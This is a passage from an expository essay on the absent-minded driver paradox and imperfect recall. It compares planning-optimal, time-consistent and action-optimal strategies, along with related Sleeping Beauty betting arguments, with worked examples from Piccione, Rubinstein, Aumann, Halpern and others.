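Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the driver's problem. Schwarz takes the agreement between the two valuations as a reason to be a halver. Baratgin and Walliser, in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, recast the driver's problem in a formal version of the Sleeping Beauty story and conclude that it supports Elga's answer of 1/3.

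Grove and Halpern thought that, under absentmindedness, the value of a game to a player in the middle of it is not well defined without further assumptions. Two ways of pricing the journey show why. Suppose that at each exit the driver can buy a claim that pays him the trip's final payoff, so that he may end up with two claims on the same trip. The break-even price if he always buys is 1.6, just as it was $33.33 for the passenger's ticket. Suppose instead that at each exit someone offers him 1.5 to abandon the trip. If he values the journey at 1.6, he refuses. But if his rule is to accept, he takes the money at the first exit and has 1.5 for certain, which is better than the 4/3 he can expect from driving on. So 1.6 is the right price for a claim he can buy again at the next exit, but a poor guide to an offer he can accept only once.

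### The money pump and what halvers can reply

Piccione and Rubinstein took no firm view on which beliefs are right, but they noticed that path beliefs can lead someone to accept a series of bets that is bad for her overall, which they described as a sort of money pump. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. A halver thinks each bet is worth five cents on average, so she always accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, so she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder would expect to lose 30 cents on each bet and would turn it down.

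This halver still has an even chance of making a profit. Halpern recounts a stronger argument, due to Hitchcock, in which she is certain to lose. Before the experiment, she pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 on tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for a bet that pays $20 on heads. She considers each bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and gains $10 on the second, for a net loss of $5. If it lands tails, she gains $15 on the first bet but loses $10 at each of the two wakings, which is also a net loss of $5.

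A halver can reply that these arguments get the stakes wrong. She knows that after tails she will face the same offer twice, without noticing the repetition, and will presumably give the same answer both times. Saying yes to Piccione and Rubinstein's deal therefore means winning $1.10 after heads and losing $2 after tails. That is a bad bet at even odds, so she can refuse it while still believing that the chance of heads is 1/2. This reply assumes that she may treat her answer now as settling her answer at the other waking. The later section on causal and evidential reasoning discusses whether she may.

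Halpern responds that the right odds depend on how the bets pay. If a bet pays at every waking, Beauty should bet as though tails were twice as likely as heads, even if she believes they are equally likely. If it pays only once per experiment, even odds are correct.

He then turns Hitchcock's argument against the thirder. Before the experiment, she pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 on heads. At each waking, she agrees to pay $20 for a bet that pays $30 on tails, but the bookmaker settles this bet only once, however often she wakes. This price might seem fair to someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3. She gains $15 and loses $20 after heads, and loses $15 and gains $10 after tails, so she too loses $5 either way. She can object that a bet settled once isn't worth what it seems to be at each waking, which is much the same defense as the halver's.

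The halver's defense has a cost, which *Bayesian Beauty* points out. On a long-standing view, to say that someone believes something to a certain degree is to say what betting odds she would consider fair. Many philosophers accept that halvers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs in cases like this one, and so they put that view under pressure. Halpern's example shows that thirders have the same problem when a bet pays once per experiment, so the money pump does not refute path beliefs. It does show that a halver cannot safely judge a repeated bet one offer at a time. (A later section describes a theorem that picks out a single belief rule by ruling out certain losses, for one particular betting arrangement.)

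## Why the best plan looks wrong at the exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin. In the bar he compares always exiting, worth 0, with always continuing, worth 1, and plans to continue. Then he comes to an exit. A driver who always continues sees both exits on every trip, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. If he leaves here, his expected payoff is

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.

If he keeps to the plan, he ends up at the motel and gets a payoff of 1. Leaving now looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar, although he has learned nothing unexpected and values the three endings as he did before.

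He may then notice that he would have made the same argument at any earlier exit and left there, so this must be the first exit, where he should continue. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he will continue at both, and he can no longer be sure that this is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this reasoning is circular. He cannot settle on either pure strategy, because if he always continues, his beliefs favor exiting, and if he always exits, he knows he is at the first exit and would do better to continue.

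### The randomized version

A driver with a coin can at least settle on a rule, but it is not the one he chose in the bar. That was to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. At an exit, let *a* be the probability he gives to its being the first, and suppose he considers continuing with probability *p* from now on. If he is at the first exit, the whole problem lies ahead, and the new rule is worth *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*). If he is at the second, he ends up at the motel with probability *p* and at home otherwise, which is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*). His expected payoff is therefore

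*a*[*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)] + (1 − *a*)[*p* + 4(1 − *p*)].

Multiplied out, this is 4(1 − *a*) + (7*a* − 3)*p* − 3*ap*². The slope is zero at *p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*). If *a* is below 3/7, that number is negative and he does best to exit for certain, so the best rule is

*p* = max{0, (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*)}.

This equals 2/3 only if *a* = 1. The first bracket peaks at *p* = 2/3, but the second falls as *p* rises, because at the second exit he wants to leave. Any chance that he is at the second exit therefore makes the best *p* less than 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find it unreasonable for the driver to rule out that chance, since his plan often takes him past the first exit.

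With frequency beliefs, the plan *p* = 2/3 gives *a* = 0.6, and the expected payoff becomes 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*². Keeping to the plan is worth 1.6, but switching to *p* = 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8. Exiting for certain, which the driver valued at 0 in the bar, now seems to be worth 1.6, the same as the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time-consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, he has no better strategy for the rest of the problem, given beliefs consistent with his plan. The test applies only after he has started, and it assumes he could commit to the new strategy from then on. With perfect recall, a strategy passes exactly when it is optimal at the planning stage, but the absent-minded driver's optimal plan fails.

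Suppose the driver has been continuing with probability *p*, so that *a* = 1/(1 + *p*). Putting this into the formula for the best new rule gives a continuation probability of 2/3 − *p*/2. His rule is time-consistent only if the new rule is the same as the old one, so *p* = 2/3 − *p*/2, which gives *p* = 4/9. He then exits with probability 5/9.

| Rule he has followed (*p*) | Chance that this is the first exit | Best rule from here on | Value of his rule in the bar |
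|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 5/12 | 12/17 | 11/24 | 1.15 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The first four rows follow a driver who keeps adopting the rule that looks best and then revising his beliefs to fit it. He overshoots by less each time and converges on 4/9. Judged from the bar, that rule is worth 4 × 4/9 − 3 × (4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is well below 4/3, and he would do better by tossing a fair coin at each exit. So the only time-consistent strategy differs from the only planning-optimal one.

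The conflict arises under path beliefs as well as frequency beliefs. If the driver puts the path-belief probability, 1 − *p*/2, into the same payoff formula, he will want to change his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 5/12. The only rule he would then keep is to toss a fair coin, which has an expected payoff of 1.25 when he plans in the bar.

### Old beliefs and a new rule

The 900 trips from the previous section show where the 1.8 comes from. A driver who follows the plan makes 900 visits to the first exit and 600 to the second. Using *p* = 1/3 from the first exit on is worth 1, and using it at the second is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3. Averaged over the 1,500 visits, that is

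(900 × 1 + 600 × 3)/1,500 = 1.8.

But he reaches the second exit 600 times only because he continues at the first with probability 2/3. If he switches to 1/3 whenever he comes to an exit, he switches at the first one too, so he reaches the second only 300 times. His 900 trips then earn a total of 900, or 1 per trip, the same as if he always continued.

In this calculation, then, the driver keeps the belief about the past that fits his old rule, while assuming that his new rule will govern this visit and every later one. Binmore suggests in *A Note On Imperfect Recall* that the paradox is less persuasive when the uncertainties can be interpreted as frequencies, and counting trips does make this mismatch easy to see.

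The two assumptions can both be true if the driver nearly always follows his plan without thinking, but on rare occasions, equally likely at any visit to an exit, something prompts him to reconsider and lets him set the rule for the rest of the trip. Three in five of those occasions will come at the first exit and two in five at the second. If he switches to 1/3 each time, he loses 1/3 on average at the first exit and gains 1 at the second, so his average payoff on these occasions rises from 1.6 to 1.8. This calculation doesn't apply to a driver who reconsiders at every exit and reasons the same way each time, because it assumes that a driver at the second exit followed the original plan at the first.

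Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, drop the first assumption. Their driver also lets his belief about where he is depend on the rule he is considering, so that a lower *p* makes it less likely that he has already passed an exit. He then maximizes

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

and the best rule is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This is still not 2/3. The quantity he maximizes is his average payoff per visit, in which trips that pass both exits count twice. A somewhat lower *p* raises that average because it reduces the number of visits by proportionally more than it reduces the total payoff. Over 900 trips he would collect about 1,150 instead of 1,200. Correcting the belief therefore makes the recommended departure from the plan smaller without removing it.

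### The two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles of rational choice that seem hard to deny. The first is that someone who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again when he acts, unless his information or preferences have changed. Under this principle, the driver should do what he decided in the bar. The second is that one should always maximize expected payoff given one's present beliefs, which seems to require the driver to switch. An agent with perfect recall can follow both principles, because a plan that was best at the start remains best at every point he reaches by following it.

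In the usual cases of time inconsistency, something changes between planning and acting. A man sets his alarm for six because he wants to go running, but when it rings he would rather sleep, because his tastes have changed. In other cases the agent learns the outcome of a chance event while carrying out the plan. The absent-minded driver still wants to get home, and all that has happened since he left the bar is that he has come to an exit, as he knew he would. That is why Piccione and Rubinstein think the example deserves to be called a paradox.

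Milano and Perea argue that the driver learns something when he reaches an exit. Their model is essentially the one Piccione and Rubinstein used to motivate frequency beliefs, in which seeing an exit lets the driver rule out having already left the highway. If that counts as new information, the first principle allows him to reconsider, and no further explanation is needed for why a different plan now looks best.

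Seeing an exit does seem to tell the driver something about the present moment. But it is odd information to act on, because he gets it on every trip, however the trip will end, and he already took it fully into account in the bar. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver's evaluation of strategies changes on the road because he learns that his circumstances are different, even though he expected this all along. Rabinowicz thinks, however, that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

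The forgetful passenger values a lottery ticket more at an intersection, but he buys it there just as he planned. His example helps to separate two comparisons that Aumann and colleagues insist on distinguishing. One is between what he does at two different times, and the other is between what he plans to do at a given time and what he then does. So a change in how the driver values his trip is not enough to show that he should change the plan. That conclusion also requires an assumption about how much of the trip he can still change.

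The writers also differ on what the driver should do if he can bind himself in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein think that committing to the planning-optimal strategy is obviously right, whatever one makes of the paradox. Milano and Perea argue that a driver who commits to 2/3 will regret it at the exit, where their analysis favors 0.53, while one who commits to 0.53 chooses a rule he considers inferior at the time. They conclude that neither commitment seems rational. Committing to 2/3 is easier to defend, since the driver does better on average over many trips, and regretting the commitment at each exit does not lower his payoff.

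### A program that can be replaced

In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein offered another version of the problem. The driver has a computer program that calculates the rational behavioral strategy for any problem of this form. He runs it at each exit, and it prompts him to type Y or N before it carries out the result. If he types Y, the program goes ahead. If he types N, he replaces it with a program that continues with some stated probability *p*\* at every exit he reaches.

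If the program computes the rational strategy, we would expect a rational driver to type Y whatever *p*\* is. Suppose it gives the planning-optimal answer, 2/3, and the driver believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. He then puts the chance that this is the first exit at 0.6. Typing Y is worth 1.6 to him and typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2*p*\* − 1.8*p*\*², which is higher for every *p*\* strictly between 0 and 2/3. Even *p*\* = 0.1 looks like an improvement, at about 1.70. But a driver who always types N will do so at the first exit too. With *p*\* = 0.1, he then leaves there nine times out of ten, and his trip is worth 0.37 on average.

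This version answers one objection to the original calculation, that a driver at one exit has no control over what he does at the next, because erasing the program determines what he does for the rest of the trip. But the driver still considers typing N while believing that he typed Y before, which is the other half of the original assumption.

Piccione and Rubinstein note that the driver will always be content to type Y only if the program computes the time-consistent rule. Their paper mistakenly gives that rule here as continuing with probability 5/9. Earlier it gives 5/9 as the probability of exiting, so the probability of continuing should be 4/9. A driver who continued with probability 5/9 would want to switch to 7/18. They add that one could easily devise a test that the time-consistent rule fails. One such test would be to ask the question in the bar, where the driver would replace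 4/9 with 2/3.

### The same conflict without absentmindedness

A plan can also stop looking best when the agent never passes through the same information set twice. The man who forgets a message before his later choice is an example. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call his problem the "match nature" game. The two messages are equally likely, and the payoffs are:

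| Message | Stop at once | Go on, choose left | Go on, choose right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| "Right" | 2 | −2 | 4 |

His best plan, worth 3, is to stop if he hears "left", and to go on and choose right if he hears "right". If he does hear "left", the plan gives him 2, but he could get 3 by going on and choosing left. As with the driver, the strategy that was best at the start is no longer best for the rest of the problem. Unlike the driver, he has learned something new, but he expected to hear one message or the other, and his plan already covered both.

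If he could switch after "left" and keep to the plan after "right", he would earn 3.5 on average, more than any strategy available to him in advance. Halpern and Pass explain that this is because he would later choose left in one case and right in the other, although a strategy must prescribe the same action at both points. If he never planned to switch, the most he could get from a strategy that chooses left later is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The gain of 1 therefore depends on whether he will remember his change of mind. If he will, he can tell the two cases apart, and the information set misrepresents what he knows. Otherwise, he will choose right as originally planned and get −6.

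The standard assumption that he remembers his strategy already causes trouble here, because it lets him infer at the later choice that the message was "right". In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) ask in what sense the two points then belong to the same information set. They propose modeling the agent as choosing a program whose internal states serve as information sets. He can decide how much to remember, and he forgets because using memory lowers his payoff. They show that in this setting, under natural assumptions about how much it lowers his payoff, judging a strategy in advance and judging it along the way give the same answer.

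Halpern and Pass's 2016 paper also considers what happens if he forgets his strategy. With the payoffs above, he could work out the best plan again at the later choice. But suppose the payoffs after "right" were −6 for choosing left and 3 for choosing right, making the two messages symmetrical. Two plans would then be equally good, each worth 2.5, and he could not work out which one he had adopted. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent man might stop whatever he heard, for a payoff of 2.

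Forgetting does not always lead to this conflict. The man who has to repeat his password forgets his own action, but his best plan, to enter R both times, still looks best at each step. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a more general result for problems without absentmindedness. It applies if, whenever two points in the same information set lie on courses of events that separated at a chance move, the agent has passed through the same information sets on the way to each. In such problems, a strategy is planning-optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. The password problem meets this condition because it has no chance moves. The message problem violates it because the man was in one information set after "left" and another after "right", and he no longer remembers which when he makes the later choice.

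### What Piccione and Rubinstein concluded

Piccione and Rubinstein used 4/9 to show that the standard model leaves out details that matter when recall is imperfect, not as advice to drivers. The tree specifies who can tell which points apart, but not whether the agent decides in advance or only when he acts, whether he can change his strategy along the way, or whether he can change it again afterwards. With perfect recall, none of this affects which strategy is best, so theorists had little reason to spell it out.

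The driver's best choice depends on what he assumes about his behavior at the other exit. He may assume that it is fixed whatever he does now, or that he will follow the same rule there as he adopts here. The first assumption, combined with frequency beliefs, supports 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper derived 4/9 from the second. They found both assumptions intuitively appealing but neither valid in every case. The second needs care because if the driver's new rule also applied to an exit he had already passed, he could not keep the old odds of having got past it. The derivation of 4/9 therefore applies the new rule only to the current exit and any ahead.

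Piccione and Rubinstein had read several proposals that made 2/3 the consistent choice, but in their reply they wrote that they were "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox. They were not surprised that it disappeared once somebody removed the ambiguities by assumption, and they noted that their commentators had made different assumptions. Aumann and colleagues had complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that nobody could produce an explicit example of the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. They argued that if a scenario must include a consistent account of how the driver reasons, it will by definition contain no paradox.

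This reply preserves the example as a puzzle about reasoning, but it gives the driver no reason to exit more often than he planned. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that theorists could at most clarify the logic of the different ways of analyzing such problems.

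## The reply that the driver controls only his present choice

In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, a driver considering a new rule at an exit assumes that he will follow it there and at any exit still ahead. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that he may not assume this. They rely on two main premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote. The first is that the driver at one exit can determine his action only there, and not at the exit "where he isn't". The second is that whatever reasoning holds at one exit must also hold at the other, and that the driver knows this.

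Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver, when deciding at one exit, takes his choice at the other as given. He expects to reason the same way there, but he cannot control that choice from where he is, which in their view would take wizardry. They agree that he has different things to consider at an exit than he had in the bar, but they find no inconsistency between the two decisions.

### Changing only the present action

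Suppose the driver continues with probability *q* at the other exit, whether he has already passed it or has yet to reach it. With frequency beliefs, he gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) and the second a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*). His two actions then have these values:

| Action now | If this is the first exit | If this is the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 |
| Continue | *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q* | 1 |

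Weighted by his beliefs, exiting is worth 4*q*/(1 + *q*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*). Continuing is therefore better by

(4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*).

If *q* is below 2/3, this is positive and he should continue for certain. But the same reasoning would make him continue for certain at the other exit, so *q* would have to be 1. If *q* is above 2/3, he should exit for certain, and *q* would have to be 0. The two actions are equally good only at *q* = 2/3, where each has an expected payoff of 1.6. He can then continue with probability 2/3 at both exits and have no reason to do anything else at this one.

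Aumann and colleagues call a rule action-optimal if the driver cannot gain by changing only his present action while following the rule at any other visit. The only such rule here is 2/3, the one he chose in the bar. The 4/9 rule, the only one to pass Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, is not action-optimal, because a driver who follows it would value continuing at about 2.15 and exiting at about 1.23.

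In the earlier calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 at an exit seemed to raise the driver's payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Suppose instead that he uses 1/3 at this exit only. If this is the first exit, he has a 1/3 chance of reaching the second, where the old rule is worth 2, so the change leaves him with 2/3. If this is the second exit, it gives him 3. The average is

3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.6,

which is no improvement. The extra 0.2 came entirely from the assumption that a driver who switches at the first exit will still be using the new rule at the second.

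Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this way of reasoning in their original paper. Economists often treat a person whose tastes will change as a series of selves, each of whom chooses only for himself and anticipates the others. In their "modified multiself approach", the driver has a self at each visit, who expects his "twin-self" to keep to the original rule whatever he himself does now. They thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson, another game theorist, for discussions that shaped this part of the paper. The two sides therefore agreed on the algebra but disagreed about whether this is the only correct way to describe the driver's choice.

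### Why the best plan always passes

It is no accident that the action-optimal rule turned out to be the best plan. To see why, imagine for a moment that the driver could continue with probability *p*₁ at the first exit and *p*₂ at the second. His expected payoff in the bar would be

*p*₁(4 − 3*p*₂).

If the probability of continuing rises slightly from *q* at both exits, the change at the first exit raises the expected payoff by 4 − 3*q* per unit of probability. Continuing at the second exit loses 3, since the driver ends up at the motel instead of at home, but he gets there only with probability *q*, so the change at that exit lowers the expected payoff by 3*q* per unit. The net effect is 4 − 6*q*, the slope of the planning payoff U(*p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*² at *p* = *q*.

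A driver at an exit adds up the same two effects. Under frequency beliefs, he weights each exit by how often he expects to reach it, 1 for the first and *q* for the second, divided by the expected number of visits, 1 + *q*, so that the weights sum to 1. His gain from continuing instead of exiting is therefore the slope of U divided by 1 + *q*. Because 1 + *q* is positive, the gain has the same sign as the slope, so he is indifferent at an exit exactly where U is flat.

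The 900 trips from the earlier sections illustrate this. At *p* = 2/3 the driver makes 900 visits to the first exit and 600 to the second. If he raises *p* by one percentage point, he continues 9 more times at the first exit, gaining 2 each time on average, and 6 more times at the second, losing 3 each time. The gain of 18 and the loss of 18 cancel. (This ignores the combined effect of the two changes, which is tiny for small changes.) Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation counts the loss at the second exit twice, once when the driver looks ahead from the first exit and once when he is at the second, so their driver wants to exit more often.

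The argument also covers best plans that use no coin. If the best *p* is 1, U cannot be falling there, so continuing must be at least as good as exiting. If the best *p* is 0, U cannot be rising, so exiting must be at least as good. The same reasoning works with more actions and more information sets. If the agent, on reaching an information set, judged some action better than one his plan uses there, a small enough shift of probability to the better action would raise his payoff as judged before the start, so the plan could not have been the best. Piccione and Rubinstein's third proposition is the general result that every planning-optimal behavioral strategy is action-optimal. Aumann and colleagues likewise call it a general phenomenon, and note that the forgetful passenger is an especially easy case. Buying a ticket at the present intersection is best for him whatever he does at the other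 one, because his gain on one ticket does not depend on whether he holds another.

In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the best plan involves no randomizing. A man makes up to three choices between left and right, and he cannot tell the first two apart. He gets 1 for choosing left every time, 3 for left, then right, then right, and nothing otherwise. His best plan is to choose left throughout. When he finds himself at one of the first two choices, he gives each a probability of 1/2, and switching to right for the rest of the problem seems worth 1.5, because it gets him 3 if this is the second choice. But if he can change only the present action, he will still choose left at the end, so switching to right gets him nothing and he should keep to the plan.

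The result depends on frequency beliefs. Suppose a driver with path beliefs follows the rule 2/3 and compares the two actions in the same way. He gives the first exit a probability of 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, and he wants to continue for certain. The rule he could keep to would be about 0.74, which is not the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the modified approach fails with these beliefs. (A halver may have a different way of evaluating his actions, which the next section considers.)

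The reply also depends on the driver having a coin. Without one, neither pure strategy is action-optimal. If he planned to continue, exiting now is worth 2 to him and continuing is worth 1. If he planned to exit, continuing now is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0. The slope argument doesn't help, because always continuing is the better of the two rules available to him but not the best *p* between 0 and 1. In this version, the paradox remains even if the driver controls only his present action.

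### Rules that pass without being best

A planning-optimal rule is always action-optimal, but an action-optimal rule may be a poor plan. dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a blog post, discusses an example with three exits that he takes from Aumann and colleagues' paper. Leaving at the first exit pays 7, at the second 0 and at the third 22, and passing all three pays 2. The driver cannot tell the exits apart. If he continues with probability *p*, his expected payoff is

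U(*p*) = 7(1 − *p*) + 22*p*²(1 − *p*) + 2*p*³ = 7 − 7*p* + 22*p*² − 20*p*³.

The slope is −7 + 44*p* − 60*p*², which is zero at *p* = 7/30 and at *p* = 1/2. At *p* = 0 the slope is negative, so exiting is better than continuing there too. This makes three action-optimal rules:

| Continuation probability | Expected payoff before the start | Expected payoff at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
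| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit. Exiting there gives him 7, whereas if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0, so he exits. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the first, second and third exits. His expected payoff from exiting now is (4 × 7 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 22)/7, or 50/7. His expected payoff from continuing is (4 × 6 + 2 × 12 + 1 × 2)/7, which is also 50/7, so he too has no reason to change what he does at the present exit.

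The rule 7/30 is at a local minimum of the payoff curve, so a driver planning in the bar would do better to choose a slightly higher or lower *p*. It is still action-optimal, because the curve is flat at a local minimum, just as it is at a local maximum.

In the bar, the driver should clearly choose *p* = 0. Yet at an exit, tossing a fair coin seems to be worth more than always exiting, 7.14 against 7. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate what he does at different exits only at the planning stage. At an exit he cannot switch from one action-optimal rule to another, because that would mean changing what he does at every exit. If he set out with *p* = 0, he should exit, and if he set out with one of the other two rules by mistake, he should keep to it. They say a driver who set out without any plan would have to think hard about what to do.

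dadadarren finds this unconvincing. When different people have to coordinate without talking to each other, they may well all pick the arrangement that pays everyone the most, so it is not clear why forgetfulness should stop the driver from doing the same. He concludes that the figure of 7.14 has no meaning, because it relies on the probability of being at a particular exit, and he thinks such probabilities are illegitimate.

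The figure is the average payoff per visit to an exit, whereas the driver earns the average payoff per trip. Suppose he makes eight trips, tossing a fair coin at each exit, and the results match the odds exactly. Four trips end at the first exit for 7 each, two end at the second for 0, one ends at the third for 22, and one passes all three for 2. The total is 52, or 6.5 per trip. But the eight trips include 14 visits to an exit. Counting each trip's payoff once for every visit means the 22 counts three times, and the average per visit is 100/14, or 7.14.

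JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's post, describes a case in which the average per visit is the right measure. A road has 1,000 exits. The first pays $100, the second nothing, and each later one $101, while passing them all pays nothing. Always leaving at the first exit earns $100. A single driver who leaves with probability 2 percent at each exit earns only $99.00 on average. Now suppose a different person decides at each exit, and everyone who made a decision on the trip receives the full payoff. If they all use the 2 percent rule, someone chosen to decide at one of the exits reached can expect $100.92, because longer trips include more people who are paid. The absent-minded driver is one person who collects once, so this higher average gives him no reason to switch to the 2 percent rule.

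Wei Dai raised a different objection to action-optimality in a 2009 blog post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asking why a driver at an exit shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. Action-optimality is more complicated, still needs a probability for being at the first exit, and can yield several answers, only one of which is right. The driver then has to go back to the planning calculation to choose among them, so the reasoning at the exit doesn't help find the right rule.

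This objection seems correct as a criticism of how to make the decision. But Aumann and colleagues set out to show that a driver who arrives with the best plan has no reason to abandon it. To show this, it is enough that every planning-optimal rule is action-optimal, even though other rules are action-optimal too.

The two approaches do lead to different advice for a driver who has set out with the wrong rule. Suppose he planned to toss a fair coin at each of the three exits and then works out at one of them that always exiting is best. He may as well make this correction. If he makes it at every exit he comes to, he leaves at the first and gets 7 instead of 6.5. If he makes it just once, at a random visit, he loses nothing on average, since exiting and continuing are both worth 50/7 to him.

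By contrast, the advice to keep to a mistaken plan is sound for the man who has to repeat his password. If he planned to enter L both times, for a payoff of 1, he will probably have entered L the first time. If he works out at the second entry that entering R both times would have been better and enters R, his entries won't match and he gets nothing. Recalculating helps him only if he also did it the first time. The example also shows that action-optimality is a weak condition, since the inferior plan meets it just because neither entry is worth changing by itself. The plan fails Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, because before the first entry the man would see that he could do better by changing both.

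With perfect recall, theorists rarely have to choose between these tests. Piccione and Rubinstein refer to a "no single improvement" property, under which a strategy is optimal if the agent can't gain by changing only what he does at any one information set. Solving a problem one step at a time then gives the same answer as solving it all at once. With imperfect recall, an agent may have to change several actions together to do better, and a driver who controls only his present action can't do that.

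### Two agents in random order

Itzhak Gilboa's contribution to the 1997 symposium removes the absentmindedness. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, he replaces the driver with two agents who want the same thing, each equally likely to act first. Neither agent controls the other, and neither had a chance to plan beforehand. Gilboa thought one can and should always set up a decision problem so that no single course of events passes through the same information set twice.

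Say one agent continues with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*. Averaging over the two possible orders, their expected payoff is

½*a*(4 − 3*b*) + ½*b*(4 − 3*a*) = 2*a* + 2*b* − 3*ab*.

If *b* is less than 2/3, this rises with *a*, so the first agent should continue. If *b* is more than 2/3, he should exit. The same goes for the other agent, so if they behave alike, they must both continue with probability 2/3, and neither can then gain by changing. This symmetric equilibrium coincides with the driver's best plan.

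Gilboa's version is attractive to anyone who doubts frequency beliefs, because an agent in it can derive them by ordinary conditioning. He acts at the first exit half the time. The other half, he is assigned to the second exit and acts only if the other agent has continued, which has probability *b*. Given that he is at an exit, the first and second exits therefore have weights 1 and *b*, as in the driver's own calculation.

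But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. Half the time the one who continues goes first and they get home. Otherwise the one who exits goes first and they end up in the disastrous area. Their expected payoff is 2, the same as from the imaginary device that gave opposite results at the two exits. The driver cannot achieve this, since he would have to know at each exit which agent he was. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that Gilboa had described a different problem. To conclude from his game that the driver should continue with probability 2/3, one has to assume that the agents behave alike, which follows when there is only one driver with one information set.

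Piccione and Rubinstein objected mainly to Gilboa's claim that his formulation is the correct one. A game can describe a situation physically or describe how the people in it perceive it, and Piccione and Rubinstein thought his game did neither. They found it hard to believe that a driver would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behavior as given. They also pointed out that in a game between separate agents, by definition, the driver can't control what he does at a later exit, which is why the paradox disappears.

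### Other limits on what the driver can revise

Battigalli allows the agent somewhat more control. As Piccione and Rubinstein explain his proposal, someone who reconsiders his plan can change his present action, and also his later actions at any information set that he would never have reached under the plan. When he reaches such a set, he knows that something has changed and can act on new instructions, but at a set the plan would have led him to anyway, he cannot tell that anything has changed and will do what the plan prescribes.

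A plan can be action-optimal and still fail Battigalli's test. Suppose a man can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on to another choice, where he gets either 5 or 0. He plans to stop, and to choose 0 if he does go on. This foolish plan is action-optimal, since going on without changing the later choice would give him nothing. It fails Battigalli's test because he would never reach the later choice under the plan, so he may revise that choice too. By contrast, the absent-minded driver's only information set contains both exits, and he always reaches it, so he can change only his present action and the answer is again 2/3. Similarly, the man who hears the message "left" cannot now revise his later choice, because under his plan he reaches it when the message is "right". He should therefore stop as planned.

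Battigalli proved that every planning-optimal strategy passes his test and that every strategy that passes is action-optimal. Some strategies pass without being planning-optimal, such as the plan to enter L both times. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that someone who cannot convey what he knows may still be able to convey an order. They also thought that Battigalli's proposal supported their own view, because many positions are possible between controlling one action and controlling everything ahead, and the decision tree does not determine which one is right.

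Halpern's 1997 paper, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, limits when the driver can reconsider. He may revise his rule for this exit and all later ones, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, but he assumes that any such review happens at the first exit. He then faces the same problem as he did in the bar, so he reaches the same answer, 2/3. Halpern showed that for a class of problems that includes the driver's, a strategy is planning-optimal if and only if it is time-consistent in this sense.

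Piccione and Rubinstein found the assumption hard to make sense of. Perhaps the driver infers from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first exit, because he would have made the change at the first opportunity. But then he should also draw inferences when he has no wish to change it, and they saw no reason why a driver who is content with his plan should rule out being at the second exit. Also, if the driver knows that he reviews his plan only at the first exit, he knows he is there whenever he is reviewing it, so the two exits no longer belong to the same information set. He could decide in the bar to continue if he is reviewing and leave if he isn't, and he would get home every time.

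In their later work on imperfect recall, Halpern and Pass propose an equilibrium in which every player chooses a strategy before the game starts and remains committed to it. The strategy must also make sense at points that nobody expected to reach. This avoids the conflict at the exit because the driver isn't deciding anything there. It is a reasonable description of an agent who can commit himself, but it doesn't address someone who has arrived at an exit and wonders whether to follow his plan.

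The economist Uzi Segal found another route to 2/3 in *Don't Fool Yourself to Believe You Won't Fool Yourself Again* (2000), which a commenter on Wei Dai's post summarizes. Segal's driver reasons that if this is the first exit and he continues, he will find himself in exactly the same predicament again, not knowing that he has already passed an exit. So he values the next exit the way he values this one. Call that value V. With frequency beliefs and a continuation probability of *p*, he has

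V = [*p*V + *p*(4 − 3*p*)]/(1 + *p*).

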